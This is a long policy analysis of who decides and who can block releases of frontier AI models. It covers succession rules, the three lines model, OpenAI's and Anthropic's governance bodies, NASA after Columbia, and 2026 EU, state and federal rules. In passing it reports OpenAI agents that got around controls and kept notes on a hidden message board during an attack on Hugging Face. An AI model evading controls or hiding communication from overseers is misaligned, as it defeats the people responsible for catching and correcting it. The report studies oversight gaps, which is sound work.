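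Finally, suppose the safety officer resigns three days before the next launch. The officer appears in every row of the table, as decider in two, blocker in two and adviser in one. The table names deputies for the officer's two decisions, but nobody inherits the right to block a launch. Staff might assume that this right passes to the deputy safety officer, while the chief executive might assume that it lapses until someone fills the post. A better rule would give the deputy all the officer's rights until the board appoints a successor. The board should make the appointment because the chief executive has an interest in choosing someone agreeable.

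The deputy also needs a list of open disputes, unanswered warnings and temporary permissions. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7 without information that its own on-call staff had, and information is even easier to lose when the person who has it is leaving. The board should ask why the officer resigned, because someone who quits three days before a launch may have been trying to stop it.

Under the April 2026 changes, a British bank has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a new senior manager, who can do the job until the regulators decide. The FCA reports that it decides 94.7% of applications within two months, and the PRA 98%. A temporary replacement could therefore hold the post without approval for almost five months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in less time than that.

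### Blame without power, and other objections

A company could name an owner mainly to have someone to blame. It might make a junior biologist the owner of biological risk, with no budget and no right to block anything, and blame that person after an accident. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person at OpenAI in a safety role who was "empowered at all". If that is right, the other safety leaders had titles without much authority. A good test of an owner's authority is whether they can delay a launch without anyone's permission, and whether any owner ever has.

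British law offers a partial answer, because it requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, not to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. A written statement can also protect a manager by showing what was not their job. But several firms told the Treasury that the regime still puts off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. This might be a bigger problem for AI companies than for banks, because AI companies compete for a small number of specialists.

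Fear of blame can also make an owner too cautious. The company could reduce this bias by requiring a signature and reasons for decisions to wait as well as decisions to launch.

Another objection is that too much depends on one or two people. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argued that under the 2024 version of the policy, safety measures no longer depended on the results of tests specified in advance but on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

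Anthropic's early thresholds turned out to be so ambiguous that somebody would have had to interpret the results even if the tests had been fixed in advance, though fixed tests would be harder to bend. Naming that person at least shows whose judgment it is. Deputies and second approvers make a company less dependent on one person, but with too many of them, each can again leave the work to the others. The PRA believes that individual accountability and the board's collective responsibility can support each other, and most of the people it consulted agreed.

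The conflict of interest is harder to answer. Anthropic's first two RSOs were co-founders with senior technical jobs, so they were helping to build the models whose risks they had to judge. Someone in that position understands the models and can stand up to a chief executive. An outsider might have neither advantage, and in Aghion and Tirole's model would often approve whatever the better-informed insiders recommended. But a co-founder's reputation, and presumably their shares, depend on the company's success, so they may unintentionally read a borderline result generously.

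A company can keep the well-informed insider as owner if somebody with less to gain checks the insider's decisions. British banks give this job to a named person, the chair of the risk committee. The chair is a non-executive, who has no part in running the bank, but has a Statement of Responsibilities like the managers the committee oversees.

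## Independent checks on the person who decides

In a British bank, the chair of the risk committee is part of a system called the three lines model. The people who run a risky activity manage its risks, a separate group helps and challenges them, and auditors check both and report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed that AI companies adopt the model because it was not always clear whether their researchers, lawyers or governance staff were responsible for managing risk.

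### Who would do each job

Schuett would make the people who build a model responsible for its risks. At a research company, this responsibility would start with each project's leader and end with one executive, such as the chief scientist. He advises against splitting it between executives because that can dilute it. Anthropic goes against this advice by having its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) jointly approve Risk Reports.

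Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff would help the builders and question their work. Lawyers can do this only if they advise and don't decide. If a lawyer can exempt a model from review, somebody else has to challenge the lawyer. Schuett thought companies should generally not give the job of questioning the builders' work to technical safety or policy teams, which rarely saw themselves as managing risk. He wrote before OpenAI and Anthropic published their safety frameworks, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) now does much of this work.

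An internal audit team would check everyone else. It is independent of management and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee. Large technology companies already have such teams, though in 2022 those teams often neglected the risks of AI to society. Smaller developers would have to create a team or give the job to at least one person.

OpenAI's hacking test of June 2026 shows how the jobs would differ in practice.

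| Job | Who would do it | What they might have done about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the risk | The researchers running the test, up to one executive | Decide which systems the agents could reach |
| Help and challenge | Security, risk and compliance staff | Object that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning |
| Check both and tell the board | Internal audit | Ask, months earlier, who could stop a test at night |

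Schuett mainly argues that the model closes gaps in coverage. He counts a risk as a gap if nobody owns it, if two teams leave it to each other, or if its owner lacks the time or expertise to manage it. Assigning the jobs should remove some gaps, and the auditors look for the rest. Schuett admitted that he had no public data showing that gaps had caused AI accidents. The Hugging Face incident is a better example than any he had. Auditors would probably not have found the secret message board, but they could have found that nobody was responsible for reporting one.

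The model is popular, but that is weak evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence was a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The audits may have made those managers feel safer without reducing the risk.

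He also took seriously the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The challengers may see only what the builders choose to show them, and may not realise it.

### What internal auditors could examine

Part-time directors depend on executives for information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Keach Hagey reported that in 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that three features had passed review when only one had. If so, an internal auditor might have helped the directors by asking to see the approvals.

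Internal auditors can affect a launch date without having a veto. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Schuett thought that internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and reported them to the board. The board might then have had staff repeat the assessment, delaying the release by weeks or months. He thought such a delay would benefit society and possibly the company. But executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

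*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. A governance audit would cover who approves releases, who can override those decisions, and how warnings reach the company's leaders. It is the cheapest of the three because auditors mostly interview people and read documents.

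Gomez and colleagues also expect its findings to stay valid the longest, because companies seldom change who decides. This seems too optimistic for the companies in question. An auditor who finished examining Anthropic's policy in March 2026 would have seen four new versions by mid-July. The paper's option of a quick review would suit such companies better than a yearly one. A quick review takes six to eight weeks and follows an unexpected event, such as a deployment without the required safety approval.

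A company can also have its documents in order and still fail to manage its risks. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies but left a known software flaw unrepaired, which attackers exploited in 2017. An auditor at an AI company should therefore do more than read the rule for halting a test. She could trigger a practice alarm at 3 a.m. and time how long staff take to stop a harmless experiment.

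### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Sam Altman as one of its members. He left in September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board would oversee launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It was unclear from the announcement whether the committee could delay a release without the full board.

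OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 made the power of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) clearer. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and the SSC remained a committee of the foundation. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safeguards and could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

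Employees would not learn this from the Preparedness Framework, which dates from six months before the restructuring. In its description, the SSC reviews decisions and the board reverses them. An engineer who relied on it might spend days trying to reach the full board with a warning that the committee could have acted on alone.

Kolter is a director of the foundation but only an observer on the board of OpenAI Group. The other three members sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so they also oversaw the business whose launches they might have to stop. To limit this conflict, OpenAI agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

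There is no public record of the SSC halting or delaying a release. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until the company met certain conditions, but declined to say whether it ever had. OpenAI has not said whether the committee played any part in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The lack of a record is hard to interpret, because executives may fix problems beforehand to avoid a confrontation with the committee. OpenAI could settle the matter without revealing secrets by publishing how many launches the SSC reviewed each year and how many it delayed.

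### The limits of Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five people with no financial stake in the company who choose and remove some of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, write that the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. They were the company's outside lawyers, so they had reason to present the design favourably.

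The trust now has that power but little other power over shareholders' decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust's special share generally carries no vote on other matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

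The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that on Thursday Anthropic will release a model they think is dangerous. They could call the directors they elected, who might persuade the board to intervene. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but the new directors would need time to understand the dispute, and the model would probably be on sale by then.

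Even the trust's majority has depended on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reported on October 7 that the trust was entitled to four of the seven seats but that one of the four was vacant. The trust had therefore chosen three directors and shareholders had chosen three, and the chief executive could break a tie. While the seat was empty, the board could in principle have loosened the safety rules against the votes of every director the trust had elected. The trust could have prevented this by naming a fourth director. The post describes the board before the share sale.

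It is less clear who can change the trust's powers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that these powers have no end date but can be amended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees vote with them. loops found no such override in the company's earlier certificate of incorporation and presumed that the trust agreement, which isn't public, contained one. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees have a reason to avoid conflict with founders whom employees support, and they have less real authority than their right to elect directors implies.

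The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, which makes them more independent of the founders. But a committee of two has no majority when its members disagree, so it needs a rule for that case.

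### Outside reviewers and reports of breaches

The trust has more direct power over information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows the trust to require an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the reviewers. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

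Heavily redacted reports on highly capable models must still have an outside review. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that too much is missing from a report. This is a good rule because a disagreement among the four cannot prevent the review.

The reviewers' comments usually come too late to affect the decision under review. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore appear 37 days after the board receives the report, which the chief executive and the RSO have normally approved before the board sees it. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews finished before the report goes to the board and the trust, and may later require this. It doesn't specify what happens if the trust rejects every reviewer the company proposes.

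Employees can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board. But a report doesn't pause a release. If an engineer reported on Monday that colleagues had skipped a required test, the model could still go on sale on Wednesday, before the investigation ended.

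About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. When Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy, it found that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An outside reviewer of procedure could easily spot a test that was three days late, but might approve one that was on time and made the model look less dangerous than it was.

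### Who could stop a space shuttle flight

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia led NASA to try harder than most organisations to separate the people who judge safety from the people who have to meet a schedule. About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way home on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

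Engineers saw the impact on film the day after launch and wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted three separate requests for pictures, all of which failed. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, looked for someone with a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody, and cancelled the request. The engineers studying the impact had sent their own request through their engineering managers instead of the flight's chain of command, and their group had no clear status under NASA's rules. To get the pictures, they had to prove that the wing was unsafe without the evidence the pictures might have provided.

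The investigators found that the shuttle programme controlled the schedule and the budget and could also waive its own technical requirements, although many people could in theory have objected to a flight. The programme had waivers for more than 3,000 critical items, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but raised few challenges. They relied on the programme for money and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own.

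This is unusually good evidence that unclear responsibility affected a safety measure, because the investigators had the emails and minutes. The engineers didn't know which route a request had to take, and Ham didn't know whose request she was cancelling. Managers also believed foam was a maintenance problem, not a danger to the crew, so clearer rules might have produced the pictures without changing anyone's mind about what to do next. The investigators thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had recognised the damage early.

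The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, an idea it drew from the US Navy's nuclear reactor and submarine programmes. Only this authority could waive technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an abnormal event and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

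NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to individual experts called technical warrant holders, each responsible for a system or a technical subject. An engineer could have had both a manager in the engineering department and a warrant holder with authority over the same part. From 2006 NASA moved the authority into the engineering departments of its research and flight centres, with parallel authorities for safety and for health. Their funding remained separate from that of the programmes they checked.

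The arrangement had an early test that June. Before the shuttle Discovery flew, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that they opposed the launch, because foam might come off another part of the tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the astronauts could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely. Its safe return doesn't prove Griffin was right, because a risky launch usually succeeds. But everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had accepted the risk.

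NASA built a weaker check than the investigators wanted, since its technical experts could refuse to agree but the head of the agency could proceed anyway. NASA's later rules separate several roles that AI companies tend to combine. The technical authority has to agree that the remaining risk is acceptable, the astronauts or their representatives consent to take it, and the programme manager formally accepts it. If the manager and the technical authority disagree, they take the dispute to the next level up. The manager may go ahead in the meantime but has to tell the people at that level. Letting the manager go ahead keeps work moving, but it would be a bad default for releasing an AI model that the company could not take back.

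OpenAI's arrangement looks more like the shuttle programme before the accident in that the chief executive decides on launches and on amendments to the Preparedness Framework, and also appoints the SAG. The SSC is further removed from the schedule, but no public document gives it its own technical staff for the detailed analyses that NASA's safety officials could not do.

### Whether overlapping checks help

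The political scientist Martin Landau would have welcomed several bodies reviewing the same launch. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), he criticised reformers who treated all duplication in government as waste. A car with two separate braking systems can still stop if one fails. If each system fails once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. Landau thought organisations could similarly become more reliable than any of their parts, and he regarded the overlapping powers in the American constitution as an example.

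Scott Sagan, who studies accidents involving nuclear weapons, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backups can make a system less safe because of how people behave. A guard who knows that there are other guards may pay less attention. Managers who trust a backup may take bigger risks. In 1986, NASA's managers launched the shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather partly because each joint in its boosters had a second rubber seal. An extra guard might also steal the nuclear material. At an AI company, each extra reviewer with access to an unreleased model could likewise leak it.

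In the earlier example of imperfect reviewers, requiring three independent approvals instead of one cut the share of unsound models released from 30% to 3%. This is Landau's case. But if each reviewer relaxes because the other two are checking, and comes to pass 67% of unsound models, the three together pass about 30% (0.67³ ≈ 0.3), no better than one careful reviewer.

Relying on the same evidence does similar damage, even if every reviewer works hard. Suppose one unsound model in ten has a fault that is missing from the test report, so every reviewer passes it. If each reviewer still passes 30% of unsound models overall, three reviewers together let through about 11%, instead of the 3% expected if their errors were independent. Adding seven more reviewers would only reduce this to about 10%. The company would do better to hire one person to run different tests.

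Landau's argument is strongest for raising alarms. If an executive has a one-in-five chance of ignoring a valid warning, sending it to two executives who act independently reduces the chance that both ignore it to one in 25. Sagan's objection applies if each executive sees the other's name on the email and assumes the other will investigate. Anthropic's channels for reporting breaches partly avoid this, because employees choose who receives a report. A company can have many ways to raise an alarm and still name one person who must respond to it.

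Schuett takes a similar position. For catastrophic risks, he would accept some duplicated work to avoid a gap. He also warns of "assurance fatigue", in which directors receive so many separate reports that they stop absorbing them, and he wants the people doing the checking to coordinate. However, reviewers who agree on their methods in advance will tend to miss the same things. They could agree on who covers what but record their conclusions before seeing each other's.

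### When another check makes responsibility clearer

A check makes responsibility clearer if staff know beforehand what triggers it, what it can do, and who can overrule it. NASA's check on the Discovery launch met this standard. The rule that any one of four parties at Anthropic can find a report too heavily redacted also mostly meets it, although someone still has to ask them to review the report.

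The SSC can halt a release, but OpenAI has published little about how the committee would use this power. In 2024 the company promised to brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, without defining a major release or setting a minimum time between the briefing and the launch. Suppose Kolter hears about a model two days before its launch and tells an executive he would like another week of tests. The executive might treat this as advice and launch on schedule. A more cautious executive might treat it as an order and wait for the committee to meet, while the committee waits for the company to reply.

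That would be an unclear veto, even though the committee's legal power is not in doubt. OpenAI could avoid it by treating a committee member's remark as advice unless the committee issues a written halt. In the halt, the committee would state what the company must do before the launch and when the committee will review the results. The company would also have to brief the committee early enough for it to meet and write a halt.

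## Laws and government agencies that share the decision

AI developers used to choose whether to write down who was responsible for safety. The European Union and California now have rules about this, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. All three sets of rules cover how developers govern severe risks, but none requires them to identify the person who makes the final decision about a launch. In June 2026 the US government also changed when two companies' models were available to the public, and published documents don't make clear which officials had the authority to do so.

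### Four roles in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, with powers that include recalling a model. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other methods. The Code's drafters expected the part for the most advanced models, reproduced in the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

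A developer that signs the Code promises to define four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Suppose a company has a filter that stops its model from answering dangerous biology questions. The head of product could own the risk, which means managing it and leading the response if the filter fails. A chief risk officer could support and monitor that work, for example by assessing risks. The head of internal audit could provide assurance by telling the board whether the process was adequate. A board committee could oversee the process. This is close to the three lines model that Schuett proposed for AI companies.

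Under the arrangement the Code treats as sufficient, the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. At OpenAI, a reported plan in July 2026 to put one executive in charge of both research and safety would have disqualified that person from the role. Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers, who also had senior technical jobs, would probably have been disqualified too. Either company could give the role to someone else or argue that a different arrangement suits it.

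Signatories also promise to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company that gave a risk owner no budget would break this promise.

The Code is much weaker on who approves a launch. Before selling a model in the EU, a signatory must determine whether its risks are acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify who in the company decides this. The company's safety framework must also be "confirmed" at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, which the Code defines as having received whatever approvals the company's own procedures require. A company with unclear procedures could therefore follow the Code without clarifying them, although it would at least have had to describe its arrangements to the EU's AI Office.

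### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect the following January (Bond, Schoeneck & King, 2025). It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other subjects, their internal governance practices and how they review their safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company (Mayer Brown, 2025). The inclusion of internal use is helpful because companies have published so little about it. But a developer could probably satisfy the review requirement by writing that "senior leadership" reviews the results.

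An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the amended text does not require developers to designate senior staff.

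The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead requires a large developer to give the state a first, second and third contact for inquiries. Few company frameworks name deputies in this way, but the contacts are only required to answer the state's questions, so all three could be lawyers with no say over launches.

| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
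|---|---|---|---|
| In force | EU rules since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What developers must set out | How they allocate responsibility for managing risk | Internal governance practices | Internal governance practices; three contacts |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | Not set in the Code | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

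*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* identifies New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents as the most obvious difference from California's law. New York also requires a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

In both states the deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, which usually involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The main exception, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes, is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would qualify. OpenAI's agents got around controls but injured nobody, and leaving notes on a hidden message board may not count as deception.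 The EU Code is simpler because it explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which a signatory must report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe so. The second trigger prevents a company from delaying its report by never making a determination. But the law doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. At OpenAI, the on-call staff knew about the message board on June 27, but the leaders of the response still didn't know on July 5. If a similar incident had to be reported in New York, the company and the state could disagree by more than a week about when the report was due.

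Both states' penalties are small for companies of this size. California lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis from the state legislature. A model that earned $2 million a day would bring in that much in half a day.

New York can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes published promises more valuable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A company that promises that its safety officer will approve every launch could owe $1 million if a product manager forgets to ask her, while one that promises only "appropriate review" has little risk of a penalty. New York's financial services department, which administers the law, can add reporting requirements that help with safety and transparency, so it probably doesn't need a new law to ask for the name of whoever approves a launch.

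### OpenAI's American and Irish companies

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 in response to both the EU Code and California's SB 53. The framework makes OpenAI's American company responsible for complying with SB 53 and its Irish company responsible for complying with the Code. Its section on responsibility is four short paragraphs long and leaves much of the Code's list unaddressed.

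| Role in the EU Code | Arrangement the Code accepts | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or independent body | Directors of OpenAI Ireland, for EU purposes |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | Two companies, but no person or post |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who runs neither research nor products | Legal and compliance reviews, and advice from the Safety Advisory Group; no executive named |
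| Assurance | Head of internal audit or similar | Internal and outside checks of security; nobody named for other risks |

OpenAI hasn't necessarily broken the Code, because the document is a public summary of a longer framework that may fill in every row. Customers, most outside researchers and possibly some employees have to rely on the summary.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on launches, while OpenAI Ireland is legally responsible for the result in Europe. A regulator therefore knows which company to pursue, but it is much less clear who decides. If the Irish directors can't refuse a launch, they have a legal responsibility they lack the power to meet. If they can, the chief executive doesn't have the final say in Europe. Either arrangement could work, but an employee in Dublin with a worrying test result needs to know which one applies. For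 details, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix it wrote 13 months before it published this division of responsibility.

The two frameworks also define severe harm differently. The newer Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the older Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If testers found that a model could contribute to an attack that kills 200 people, the Frontier Governance Framework would apply. The procedure for approving the launch is in the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover harm on that scale, though the same people would probably still make the decision.

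OpenAI's incident procedures overlap in a similar way. The company has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, and either may cover an incident that it has to report. OpenAI later admitted that its agents' behaviour that summer had not fitted neatly into either category. If each team thinks the other's plan applies, a five-day deadline could pass while both wait.

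The Code also requires a signatory's framework to describe any process by which governments influence its decisions to develop or release a model. OpenAI's summary mentions feedback from the US government and the European Commission as part of identifying risks. It has no procedure for handling a government's request to postpone a launch, and OpenAI received such a request within a month.

### The June order on voluntary access

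On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, and that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, welcomed the cut because companies could comply without delaying their launches.

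Several agencies design a classified test of hacking ability, and the order clearly gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the final decision on which models it covers, as Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The review is also clearly optional. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval. On paper, the NSA can classify a model and the government can advise, but the developer decides whether to release it.

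Sacks wrote that officials had agreed to cover only models with a meaningful step up in hacking ability, not "incremental version numbers of existing models". That distinction could lead to the same argument that companies have about whether a retrained model is an update or a new one. The government was supposed to take about two months to work out the details, but the first dispute arose in ten days.

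### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

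The department cited national security but did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it most likely relied on export controls, which let it impose a licence requirement immediately by letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Export controls are hard to apply to such access because using software over the internet has not traditionally counted as exporting it. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

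The two sides also disagree about what happened beforehand. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes two other theories. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the order continued the administration's older quarrel with Anthropic over military use of its models.

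If Sacks is right about the request, both sides had reason to think the decision was theirs. Anthropic could point to an order, less than two weeks old, that ruled out mandatory approval, while the administration could still use export controls. But the models became unavailable on June 12 because the Commerce Department deliberately ordered it, not because of this disagreement.

Unclear authority may better explain why the government acted after the launch and not before it. Fable went on sale while officials were still designing the voluntary review, so no agency had an agreed procedure for objecting in advance. If Anthropic is right that the government already knew about the vulnerabilities, an official responsible for objecting to releases could have raised them before any customer depended on the model. But officials may have known about the vulnerabilities and not worried about them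 until Amazon's report, so unclear authority is only a possible explanation.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of partners, and Sam Altman wrote that this was "at the request of the US government". OpenAI shared the partners' names with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. These dates and statements appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

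No official publicly cited a legal power for the request, and OpenAI could in theory have refused. But Anthropic had lost its two best models two weeks earlier, after reportedly refusing a request. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that a White House official told CNBC the government does not give approval for private companies' releases. It also cited two people who said the administration had started choosing which companies could use new models early, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves.

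The official's statement could be right about formal authority, because no published rule requires OpenAI to get approval, but actual authority seems to have moved to the government for those 12 days. The delay was deliberate, as it was with the Commerce Department's letter. Unclear rules may have made it longer, since OpenAI had no published standard to meet and officials had no deadline for answering, but there is no evidence of how the 12 days were spent.

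The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided to keep it private. Companies not invited to the briefings did not know what was in it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists things that outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

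Conner argued in an August article that these steps together created a de facto licensing system, though no single step did. He wrote it for the Center for American Progress, the think tank where he works, which often opposes the administration. His argument seems fair for the summer of 2026. OpenAI's own statements support his account of GPT-5.6, and the Commerce Department's letter showed what could happen to a company that refused. It is less certain that the government has kept the same control since, because the rules that would show this are secret.

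Authority inside the government is unclear too. If the NSA's director decides that a new model is not advanced enough for review, the Commerce Department could apparently still use export controls against it, since the department's power doesn't come from the June order. A developer that has satisfied one agency therefore can't be sure that another won't act. The NSA's test also covers only hacking, so a company that treated a good result as general clearance would have learned nothing from it about biological risk.

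### Proposals for a power to block releases

A few days before the June letter arrived, Dario Amodei argued in an essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, that the government should have formal authority to "block or deter deployment" of a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The letter met few of these conditions. It followed a report from a company that invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and it applied no published standard. Amodei isn't neutral about the idea, because rules that bind every developer are less of a burden for a company that already does much of the testing.

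Other proposals focus on how the government would use such a power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, recommends published thresholds and time limits. She points out that the government has long published the key lengths covered by its encryption export rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could similarly publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review without publishing the test. Mowshowitz reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that Representative Lori Trahan has suggested the government accredit private inspectors, who would work inside the companies and call in regulators when a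 company falls short.

Any of these would need a default for when the agency does not respond. If a model can go on sale after 30 days unless the agency objects, an understaffed agency will miss some dangerous ones. If the model must wait for approval, an official can punish a company by leaving its application unanswered, without giving reasons that a court could examine. For most models, silence should probably count as consent. The agency could keep an emergency power to suspend a model for perhaps ten days, after which it would have to persuade a judge that the suspension should continue. This approach is compatible with the argument in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) that any licensing of a model's weights should carry First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

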